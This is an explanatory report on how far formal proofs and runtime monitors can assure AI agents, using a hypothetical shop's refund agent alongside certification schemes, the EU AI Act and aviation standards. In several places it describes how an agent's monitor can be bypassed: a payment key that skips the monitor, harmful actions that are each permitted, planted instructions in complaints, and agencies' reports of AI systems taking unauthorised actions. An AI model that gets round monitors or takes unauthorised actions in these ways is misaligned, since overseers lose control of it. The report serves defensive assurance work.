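The original policy failed to stop the grinder fraud because it lacked a rule about totals. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) measured how much such an omission can matter, using 20 written scenarios in which an agent uses outside tools. Twelve involve a single action and eight combine several. In one combination, the agent reads customer records from a database and then posts an update to a project page on GitHub. Each tool is harmless on its own, but an agent that uses both can publish the records.

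With the full set of rules, a checker written in ordinary code judged all 20 scenarios correctly. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations of actions, it still got all 12 single actions right but allowed four combinations it should have blocked. A language model that judged the same facts fell from 20 correct answers to 15 when they removed the explicit rules from its prompt.

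The weakened checker was just as deterministic as the full one. Ravindran and Deochake warn that even their main version, written in a logic language, is an executable policy and "not ... a proof that the policy is complete". Their benchmark is small, and a perfect score on 20 scenarios is weak evidence about untested combinations. They recommend scenarios written by independent authors and mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately breaks a rule to see whether any test fails.

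### Harm through permitted actions

Another rule about amounts would not help with the working kettle, because the agent is doing something it often should do, and the harm depends on a fact the monitor doesn't have. A coding agent can cause the same problem by adding a back door to a file it has permission to edit.

Sistla and colleagues found the same limit in the runs that Tether could not fully model: 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required inspecting content, which no formal runtime monitor does. They suggest pairing Tether with a language model that classifies the content, but the guarantee then holds only if the classification is correct.

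Sometimes a business can change its process so that a rule can cover such a harm. If the shop refunds the customer only after the warehouse has scanned the returned kettle, the monitor can look up the scan. But somebody then has to open the parcel, and the shop has to pay postage on a £40 kettle. Together, these may cost more than the fraud.

### A wrong picture of the environment

The limit per customer depends on each customer account belonging to a different person, and the fraudster with fifty accounts violates that assumption. Proofs often contain assumptions like this that nobody notices. The best-documented case is WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s.

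When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to confirm that both know the network's password and to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Vanhoef and Piessens, presented a practical attack on this "four-way handshake", which was 14 years old and had a security proof. Vanhoef's slides on the attack (2017) list two earlier proofs, one that the negotiated key stays secret and one that the protocol that encrypts data with it is secure.

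The attack exploits a retry. When the third message arrives, the phone sends the fourth and then installs the key. Because radio links are unreliable, the access point resends the third message if it doesn't receive the fourth. The phone then installs the same key again and resets a counter called the nonce. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

The reset matters because the phone computes a stream of bits k from the key and the nonce, and combines each packet p with that stream. If the nonce repeats, so does the stream. With ⊕ for the operation that combines them (exclusive or), two encrypted packets c₁ and c₂ then give:

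```
c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k
c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k
c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂
```

XORing two packets encrypted with the same keystream cancels the keystream out. An attacker who can guess the first packet, which is often routine traffic, can then compute the second without learning the key.

Both theorems still held. The key stayed secret, and the encryption is secure if no nonce repeats under the same key. But the handshake proof covered which key the two sides agree on, not when or how often a device installs it. The shop's double payment had the same cause, since the model left out the retry that followed a timeout.

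Fixing WPA2 was also difficult. *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) showed that attackers could still make devices reinstall the key for group traffic by combining two kinds of message. It concluded that prevention was harder than expected and called for a formal model of the standard. By 2020, there was such a model, which allowed nonces to repeat. Researchers used it to reproduce the attacks without the countermeasures and to prove that certain countermeasures are enough. Formal methods could therefore handle the problem, but only after someone had found the attack and added the missing step to the model.

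For agents, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 is a reminder that isolation can be in place and still not suffice.

### How engineers argue that a control is enough

Safety engineers deal with sufficiency by starting from the losses and working back to the controls. One widely used method of hazard analysis is STPA, which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst lists the losses that matter, draws the system as a set of controllers and the actions they can take, and considers four ways in which each action could lead to a loss. For the action "pay a refund", the result might begin like this:

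| How the action can go wrong | In the shop | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The bank rejects an approved refund and the monitor denies every retry | Alert staff to approved refunds that are still unpaid after two days |
| It happens when it shouldn't | A customer gets a refund for a working kettle | Require a photo or the return of the kettle |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The shop pays after the manager has withdrawn the approval | Check the approval in the same step as the payment |
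| It goes on too long | Fifty refunds of £199 | Cumulative limits |

The approval rule addresses only part of the second row. The method makes the other rows harder to overlook, but an analyst can still leave a loss off the list, and no theorem can establish that the list is complete.

Adversarial testers are good at finding missing rules and false assumptions that the analyst overlooked. The shop could give testers the full policy and pay them to keep trying to get money out of the agent. When attacks got past Tether, Sistla and colleagues could trace them to specific faults, such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file a second name. Fixing such a fault removes it for good, whereas a model that reviews commands may fail again on a similar input. But if the testers find nothing, the shop has learned only that these testers failed in the time they had.

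The remaining step is to estimate the residual risk, the expected loss when all the controls work. Suppose the shop pays 300 small refunds a month, worth £180,000 a year. Staff investigate 200 past refunds chosen at random and find six that were undeserved. The best estimate is that 3% of refunds are undeserved, a loss of £5,400 a year. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%, or from £2,000 to £11,600 a year.

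This estimate assumes that next year's customers will behave like last year's. That assumption fails as soon as somebody publishes a complaint that always works. The proven limit is then far more useful, because it caps the loss whatever the attacker does. If staff review the small refunds every Monday morning and stop the agent when they find an attack, the attack can last at most a week. That week touches eight calendar days, so the loss is at most £8,000. This bound depends on the Monday review catching the attack.

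### A short assurance case for the refund agent

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated doubts, that a system is acceptable for a given use. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

People are most tempted to leave the doubts out of a safety case, but a case written to confirm that a system is safe is unlikely to reveal its hazards. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the work on the case had suffered from a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

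Suppose the shop's management will tolerate £10,000 a year in undeserved refunds to ordinary customers, and £10,000 from any single attack. The top claim of the assurance case is that the agent stays within both figures. The claims below it might be:

| Claim | Evidence | Can a proof support it? | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor never exceeds its limits | Induction proof | Yes | The production code may differ from the model |
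| Every refund passes the monitor | List of keys, daily comparison with the provider's statement | Partly, for a given configuration | An engineer may hand out a key in an emergency |
| The monitor reads true amounts and totals | Tests of the code around the monitor | Partly, if the code is small | The payment provider may change its data format |
| One attack costs at most £8,000 | The daily limit and the Monday review | Only the arithmetic | A tired reviewer may miss a pattern |
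| Ordinary customers cost at most £10,000 a year | Sample of 200 refunds | No | The interval extends to £11,600 |
| The analysis includes every serious loss | Hazard analysis, adversarial tests | No | Nobody has considered staff who work with a fraudster |

The proof supports the first claim almost completely and contributes to three others. It does nothing for the last two.

The case currently fails because the sample is too small to support the claim about ordinary customers. The shop could investigate 800 refunds instead of 200. If 3% of those were also undeserved, the upper end of the interval would fall to about £8,000 a year, and the claim would have decent support. A larger sample can't settle the doubt about staff. Neither limit covers a manager who approves false refunds for a friend, since both limits count only unapproved refunds. The shop would have to extend the analysis, probably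 with a limit on what one manager can approve.

### Can anybody prove sufficiency itself?

Some researchers want proofs to cover more of this table. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee based on three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its environment, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the refund agent, the world model would have to represent customers and kettles as well as the payment log.

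Formal proof is attractive because tests can never cover every input and every future situation. It also requires its users to write down their assumptions about the world, so that outsiders can examine them. For example, an assumption that each customer owns one account would at least appear in the document.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody can turn the relevant parts of the world into one. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, which leaves about 80% that the tool did not address.

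Dickson considers biology harder still. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. He expects at best rough estimates over short periods.

Nora Ammann (2025) replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being precise. For example, a model can claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. She calls this sound over-approximation, meaning that the model includes everything that could happen and perhaps much that couldn't. For the virus, she would check whether any of its proteins can get it through the surface of a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect anybody, so there is no need to simulate a body. The check would also reject some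 useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

She also rejects the choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a guarantee can be a proven bound, for example that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its limit. If a monitor detects that reality has departed from the model, a simpler backup controller can take over. The verifier then only has to prove that the system can still recover over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that it will be safe forever.

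A guarantee depends on a model, so it makes sense to monitor for signs that the model is wrong. A commenter on Ammann's reply likes the idea of monitoring but says it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee, which overlooks this dependence. The commenter's other objection has more force. It is that the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible is "risible". One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but, as she notes, its error has no certified bound. The example is evidence that useful approximations exist, but not that anybody can prove them sound.

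People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Another commenter on Ammann's post challenges her to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology. She had already written that the approach suits fields with solid science, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe systems, argues in the comments on Dickson's essay that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. A respondent accepts this for a program's own behaviour, since one can prove, for example, that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a series of ordinary, permitted requests could still cause harm by triggering an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To rule that out, the proof would need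 a model of every server the program might contact.

The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Dickson expects formal verification to remain worthwhile for critical software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, broadly supports formally verified software in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Ammann does not promise safe chatbots. They mainly disagree about applications between critical software and chatbots, such as biology, and about how much AI will help. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up both the modelling and the proofs. Dickson agrees about the proofs but expects the modelling to stay hard.

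Tether (2026) is a small test of that disagreement. It has the same three parts: a model of what commands do to files and networks, seven invariants as the specification, and Lean as the verifier. Its worst-case assumption about copied data is an over-approximation in Ammann's sense. Language models helped with the proofs, as both sides predicted. The faults were in the link between the real machine and the model, where Dickson expected trouble, but engineers could find and fix them, which supports Ammann's position for closed systems such as a computer. Neither Tether nor the proofs by Garby and colleagues and by Santos-Grueiro include a model of people, so Dickson's objection about open environments still stands.

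The shop can limit its losses from the refund agent without a model of customer psychology. It can assume that every customer lies, which is a sound over-approximation, and the daily limit still caps the loss at £1,000. This works because the harm is money that leaves through one channel, where the monitor can count it.

The email rule has no such natural limit, since a single message could contain the whole customer list. The shop can add a limit by having the agent start each complaint with an empty context and read only the complaining customer's record. A bad email can then expose only that customer. With fifty complaints a day, the worst case is fifty exposed records a day, a figure the management can at least discuss with its regulator.

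## What existing certificates, assessments and laws examine

The shop wrote its assurance case for its own management. An insurer or a large customer will usually want something shorter, such as a certificate from an independent body. Companies that build or run agents can already buy several certificates and assessments. None of them requires a formal proof, and most don't cover whether the agent pays refunds it shouldn't.

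### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit, in which auditors first review the documents and design of the management system, then check whether it works in practice. The auditors come from an accredited certification body, meaning one that an outside body has assessed. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

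The vendor of the refund agent could hold this certificate even if its agent pays £240 without an approval. The auditors check whether the vendor has identified the risk of wrong payments, made somebody responsible for it and dealt with failures, but they don't recompute the monitor's decisions.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has some value alongside a proof. On 14 May, an engineer gave the agent a direct key to the payment provider, and no theorem about the monitor could have prevented this. A vendor with a good management system would have a procedure for such emergencies, with a named approver and an expiry time for the key. The certificate is modest evidence that the vendor follows procedures like this, though an annual audit is unlikely to examine that afternoon.

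### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 concerns the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025 as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover risks that SOC 2 leaves out, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate is valid for 12 months if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months.

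According to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for the scheme, an auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can get a certificate. Of the existing schemes, this one comes closest to examining the refund agent. An auditor with that access could find the £200 limit and check whether calls to the refund tool actually pass through the monitor first.

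The prompts are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Even 3,000 independent tests without a violation would show with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That conclusion also requires the prompts to be a representative sample of what the agent will receive, and adversarial prompts are not meant to be representative. Quarterly retests help because the vendor may have changed the model, but a vendor that releases weekly ships about a dozen versions between tests.

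Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools it has. The refund agent's vendor could submit a version without the reporting tool, whose key bypasses the monitor. A vendor can also meet some of the controls through documentation alone. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a control that requires the vendor to "implement or document guardrails" against the use of AI for cyberattacks.

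The main objection is that AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings came out too high. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also carries out the first gap assessment and helps the vendor fix what it finds, so AIUC then tests an agent it helped prepare.

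AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly, because the company loses money if certified agents cause losses. This is a real incentive that the rating agencies lacked, but it applies only to losses the insurance covers. If the refund agent leaks customer data and the policy caps or excludes such claims, most of the damage falls on other people. AIUC also collects certification fees well before any claims arrive, which matters to a young company that needs to grow. A long record of claims on certified agents would be better evidence than either argument, but a scheme from 2025 cannot have one yet. ISO/IEC 42001 depends less on such incentives because an outside accreditor oversees its certification bodies.

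### BSI's assessments of applications and products

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three assessments that the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched on 14 October 2026. One prepares makers of biometric systems for an examination under EU law. The other two could apply to the refund agent.

In the performance assessment, BSI tests a finished application, such as a chatbot, together with the company's own prompts, data and guardrails. It can measure qualities of the application's text: whether answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the facts, how toxic the language is, and how good the summaries are. An agent that pays £240 without an approval and then writes "Your refund has been paid" could do well on all of these measures, because the sentence is correct, relevant and polite.

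The risk management assessment covers how a developer identifies and controls the risks of one product. It draws on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and on ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to AI risk management. A developer who passes receives a certificate, a technical report and the right to show BSI's Mark of Trust. The assessment comes closer to addressing sufficiency, since a developer should have identified a risk such as fifty refunds of £199. The vendor could offer the induction proof for the cumulative limit as evidence of control, although neither framework requires such a proof.

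### The assessment of FIOR's agent gateway

FIOR, a British company founded in 2025, sells something much closer to a reference monitor. Its AI Gateway sits between agents and a company's systems. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that each agent gets a digital certificate tied to its hardware. The certificate contains the agent's constraints on matters such as scope, rate, time and network. FIOR supports at least 45 such constraints. The gateway checks each action the agent attempts against its constraints and the customer's policy, and blocks anything outside them. It also signs every action and records it in a chained log. FIOR calls its identity technology "deterministic", but a buyer could easily think the word describes the gateway's decisions.

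In November 2026, FIOR announced that NCC Group had assessed version 26.2 of the gateway. NCC Group is one of the first three test laboratories in a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency (NCC Group, 2025). Under the scheme's method, Principles Based Assurance, NCSC breaks general principles into specific claims in advance. Assessors review the vendor's evidence and grade each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. NCC Group examined 72 claims about the gateway and found none unmet and none resting on an assumption.

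The only claim in doubt was that disabled people can install, use and maintain the gateway securely. The assessors were not satisfied that FIOR had shown this, and they recommended tests against the usual web accessibility guidelines.

NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) sets out what assessors look for. The April 2025 edition has 70 claims under 18 principles. NCSC reviews the document every year, which may explain why FIOR's assessment had two more claims.

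| Theme | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design and development | 19 | The vendor has tested each third-party component before first use |
| Security of the build environment | 10 | Only authorised staff can change the build environment |
| Deployment and maintenance | 10 | Customers can verify that an update is genuine |
| Communication with customers | 6 | Customers get a year's notice before support ends |
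| Use, design and operation of the product | 25 | The product protects its logs against alteration |

None of the 70 claims is about whether a gateway allows and blocks the right actions. The NCSC document excludes any assessment of how well a product performs its intended function, "security or otherwise", and leaves that to other services. The closest claims are that the vendor has recorded its requirements and has a test plan that covers them. An assessor may therefore see FIOR's own tests of the policy engine, but does not have to judge whether the engine would block an unapproved £240 refund.

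NCSC wants assessors to treat any claim that falls short as a risk to the principle behind it, so the result also shouldn't be read as a score of 71 out of 72. A doubt about accessibility hardly affects the shop's money, but a single doubt about whether the gateway verifies remote commands before executing them could make the other 71 results irrelevant.

The assessment supports part of Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof, and this is worth having, since a policy is useless if an attacker can take over the gateway that enforces it. If the shop puts its refund agent behind the gateway, however, most of the compliance claim remains open:

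- The reporting tool's key still works if the payment provider accepts it from outside the gateway.
- The manager's approval is a fact in the shop's database. Somebody has to connect that database to the gateway and make sure that each approval pays for only one refund.
- A limit on the rate of refunds might stop the fraud with the £199 grinders, but only if the shop thinks of setting one.
- The gateway can establish which agent is acting, but not that a person or business has legally authorised it to act for them.

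FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's organisation, but Biometric Update notes that the assessment report documents outbound connections to a control plane (a central management service) that FIOR hosts. The report does not specify what data these connections carry, which a shop with a rule against sending customer data outside would need to know. If the service can also change policies or revoke agents, it belongs to the shop's trusted computing base.

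The findings apply only to version 26.2, and later releases need reassessment, so a customer who installs every update may soon be running an unassessed version. FIOR's chief executive says the process took under six months. GRC Solutions, another test laboratory, explains that the scheme does not issue certificates. The vendor gets a report to share with customers and may use the label "NCSC CRTF – Cyber Resilience Assessed".

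A formal proof could count as evidence in such an assessment, since NCSC accepts various kinds, including documents, interviews and test results. But the current list has no claim about the gateway's decisions for the proof to support. NCSC could assess such claims with its existing method. *Making principles based assurance a reality* describes NCSC's plans for a range of services that use the same approach, each with its own document of principles and claims. A document for agent gateways could include complete mediation and correct policy decisions.

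### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its most detailed technical duties on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists the main high-risk areas, which include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Refunds for coffee machines are not on the list. But if the shop sold in the EU and let the same agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would become a high-risk system, because Annex III covers assessing people's creditworthiness.

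Article 9 of the Act would then require the system's provider, normally the company that develops it, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 12 requires automatic logs. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does.

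A proven monitor would be strong evidence under Article 15, because no injected instruction can get a forbidden call past it as long as the proof's assumptions hold. It would help less with Article 9, which requires the provider to judge the risk that remains when every control works. The Act doesn't require or mention formal proofs, but a provider may include one in the technical documentation.

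For every area in Annex III except biometrics, Article 43 prescribes internal control, which means the provider examines its own quality management and technical documentation, then declares that the system conforms. The instalment agent could therefore lawfully go on sale without any independent assessment, although regulators could examine it later.

The provider of a high-risk biometric system may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, which is an assessor that a national authority has designated. BSI's assessment for biometric systems follows the notified-body procedure, in which the assessor reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where relevant, the model and its data. BSI does not yet have the designation, so for now its service is only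 preparatory. DEKRA, a German testing company, received accreditation for the same kind of work from the Dutch Accreditation Council in March 2026, but it has not announced a designation.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. They matter here because somebody has to decide what level of robustness is "appropriate". CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies in charge, missed their original 2025 deadline, and the Commission cited the delay when it proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028.

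techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes EN 304 223, a European AI security standard published in December 2025 that sets minimum measures against threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. But techUK does not present it as a harmonised standard under the Act, and the companion document on assessing conformity was still in development.

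The table compares the schemes and the two legal routes:

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Evidence | Who authorises the assessor | How long the result lasts | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Documents, procedures in use | An accreditation body | 3 years, with annual audits | Not required |
| AIUC-1 | An agent that the vendor selects | Code, settings, logs, adversarial prompts | AIUC | 12 months, with tests every 3 months | Not required |
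| BSI performance assessment | A finished application | Tests of its outputs | BSI, under its own scheme | Unclear | Not required |
| BSI risk management assessment | How a developer controls one product's risks | Technical assessment | BSI, under its own scheme | Unclear | Not required |
| NCSC Cyber Resilience Testing | A product's ability to protect itself | Documents, interviews, test results | NCSC | One version of the product | Not mentioned, but the kind of evidence is open |
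| AI Act, internal control | A high-risk system | The provider's own documentation and tests | Nobody, as the provider assesses itself | Until a substantial modification | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, notified body | Mainly high-risk biometric systems | Documentation, quality management, sometimes models and data | A national authority | Up to 4 years, or until a substantial modification | Not mentioned |

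A vendor with a proof could submit it as extra evidence in several of these procedures. But no assessor in the table has to read the theorem and its assumptions, so a buyer can't infer from any of these results that anyone has read them.

### State laws on audits and auditors

In the United States, Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. How much this helps a buyer depends on who must be audited and what the auditor must examine. For instance, an audit of a model developer's safety procedures would not reveal which payment keys a shop has given its agent.

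Two California bills from 2025 deal with the assessors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and developers with a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would make certificates much more valuable to vendors and a lenient certifier more harmful. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. That addresses the objection to AIUC-1, where the company behind the scheme decides who may audit. But enrolment can only establish that an auditor may do the work, not whether the auditor checks the monitor, the keys or only the vendor's paperwork.

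### Guidance from cyber agencies and work on agent identity

Government guidance is closer to the refund agent's design than any of these laws. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint advice on agents. According to Biometric Update's summary, they want continuous authentication while an agent runs and a central point that makes a policy decision about every action, which is essentially a reference monitor with complete mediation.

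After several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, the NCSC added interim guidance in August. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task needs, and short-lived credentials. It also recommends that companies block network access by default, keep tamper-proof logs and be able to stop an agent at once. Short-lived credentials would have limited the damage on 14 May, since the engineer's emergency key would have expired automatically. The guidance is advisory, so no assessor checks whether a company follows it.

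The agencies' advice assumes that a system can reliably determine which agent is acting and on whose authority. Standards for this are still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments on how companies should identify agents, grant them permissions and trace their actions to a responsible person. The paper proposes a demonstration project using existing identity standards, but no certificate.

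The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, set up a group on the same subject in July, with the backing of 54 governments and 48 companies. Part of its task is to develop a model for proving that a citizen or business has legally authorised an agent to act for it, which FIOR's gateway cannot establish by itself. For the refund agent, such a model could let the payment provider verify the manager's approval directly, so the shop's approval database would no longer be the only evidence of it.

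## What a certificate for such an agent would require

No current AI certification scheme requires an assessor to examine a formal proof, so an organization that wants a certificate based on one has to look to other fields for a model. Aviation and the security evaluation of products such as smart cards already certify products partly on formal evidence. In both fields, the assessor also examines a good deal besides the proof.

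### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The vendor first writes a security target, which defines the product, the threats it must withstand, what its operating environment must provide, and the functions that counter the threats. A licensed laboratory then examines the product against this document at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EAL1 to EAL7). At higher levels, the laboratory examines the vendor's claims more thoroughly, whatever those claims are.

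A buyer therefore has to read the security target as well as the assurance level. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002, but the requirements behind it assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", which is a poor description of internet users. A certificate for a refund agent could be equally genuine but worth very little if it assumed that no complaint contains planted instructions.

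Only the top two levels require a formal proof. In the current edition, Common Criteria (2022), both require a formal model of selected security policies, and EAL7 adds formal descriptions of the product's functions and high-level design. Both also require an independent vulnerability analysis that must show the product resists attackers with high attack potential. A proof doesn't exempt the vendor from this analysis, nor should it, because an attack may use something the model leaves out, as the attack on WPA2 did. For the refund agent, evaluators might cut the connection halfway through a payment, submit an amount in euros, or look for a second key that can pay refunds.

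Common Criteria describes EAL7 as practical only for products with tightly focused security functions. A refund monitor is narrow enough, while an agent that browses the web and writes its own programs is not. The standard also describes EAL4 as the highest level vendors can probably afford when retrofitting an existing product, so anyone who wants a proof should design the monitor to be proved from the start.

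DCSSI's *Target of evaluation's security policies formal modelling* (2008), a note from what was then the French government's information security directorate, explains how evaluators should handle a proof. The vendor hands over the source of the formal model, the proofs, the reasons for trusting the tools, and a justification of everything the proofs assume. The evaluators check the proofs with the vendor's tools. They also draw up their own ideal list of properties, compare it with the properties the vendor modelled, and make the vendor justify any gaps.

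Version 3.1 of Common Criteria, then new, let vendors choose what to model and gave evaluators no criterion for challenging the choice. DCSSI kept the comparison anyway. For the refund agent, the comparison could matter more than checking the proof. A vendor might submit a valid proof that the monitor never pays a large refund without an approval on file. Lean would accept that proof even if one approval could be used for two refunds, but an evaluator whose list included a rule against this would notice that the proof didn't cover it.

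The US government's catalogue of security controls has a similar requirement. Its entry *SA-17(1) Formal Policy Model*, as copied on myctrl.tools, requires the developer to prove that the policy model is consistent and sufficient to enforce the chosen policy. "Sufficient" has a narrower meaning here than in an assurance case, because the proof only has to show that the model enforces whatever policy the organisation chose. A policy with no limit on repeated £199 refunds could therefore meet the requirement.

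### Aviation

Aviation authorities accept software mainly on the basis of DO-178C, a standard from 2011 that sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure. Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, level D has 26, and level E has none. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "deny if the refund exceeds £200 and has no approval", this takes three tests: £240 without approval, £240 with approval, and £150 without approval.

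A supplement, DO-333, lets a manufacturer replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not, and the manufacturer must justify every assumption. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, since a proof about source code does not cover the processor. Airbus has used formal methods this way for years, including proofs in place of some tests of individual program parts, as Jean Souyris and colleagues describe in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009).

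Proofs depend on tools, and aviation has rules for those as well. If a manufacturer relies on a tool's output instead of doing a required check, and nobody verifies that output, the tool must be qualified, which means there must be evidence that it is fit for its task. The requirements are stricter for tools that could introduce a fault into the product than for tools that could only fail to detect one.

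Among the refund agent's tools, the compiler that produces the monitor's machine code could insert a fault, while Lean's proof checker could only miss one. A language model that wrote the proof needs no qualification, because Lean checks its work. No such checker verifies a language model's translation of the handbook into rules. Given the defects that Yu and colleagues found in rules drafted this way, that model would be unlikely to qualify, so people would have to review every rule.

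ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft systems, comes closest to the agent's design. It covers a "complex function" that the usual methods cannot verify, such as a learned controller. A safety monitor watches the function or its effects during flight (ASTM, 2021). If the function misbehaves or drives the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disconnects it and starts a simpler recovery function.

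The trusted components must still be shown to be trustworthy. AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), reproduces a requirement that they meet the design assurance level set by a safety assessment. An earlier edition of the standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), was meant to help applicants give a civil aviation authority evidence that such a design keeps a drone acceptably safe. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps this from affecting the system's safety.

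### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

The same division of labour applies to agents: a small trusted component limits a large untrusted one, and the argument doesn't depend on understanding the large one. The agent has an advantage over an aircraft because the refund monitor can almost always refuse and pass the complaint to a member of staff, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and so needs a recovery function that works.

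The comparison fails over the environment. Suppose a drone must stay above 30 metres. It descends at up to 10 metres per second, and its recovery function reacts within half a second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The height it loses before it stops descending is:

```
v × t + v² / (2a) = 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 15 metres
```

The monitor therefore has to take over at 45 metres, plus a margin for wind and sensor errors. Engineers can measure all of these quantities, and the formula doesn't change over time.

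The shop can make a few calculations of this kind, such as the most it can lose in a day. But no formula gives the share of customers who will lie about a kettle, and that share may change as soon as the policy becomes known. Customers, unlike a physical force such as gravity, can look for gaps in the monitor's threshold.

Aviation has had the same difficulty where its safety depended on people. Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed that pilots would counter a false activation within seconds. In two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, MCAS worked as specified but received false data, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The case for an agent that deals with the public depends much more on assumptions about people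 than the case for an aircraft does.

### The certificate's contents

Suppose the shop has withdrawn the reporting tool's key, made every approval usable only once and added the cumulative limits. Its staff have also investigated 800 small refunds and found 24 that were undeserved. A certificate that covers the whole chain, from the theorem to the losses, might then look like this:

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
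|---|---|
| System and versions | Hashes of the monitor, the policy, the payment service and the code that connects them. The list of tools. The model and prompt behind the test results |
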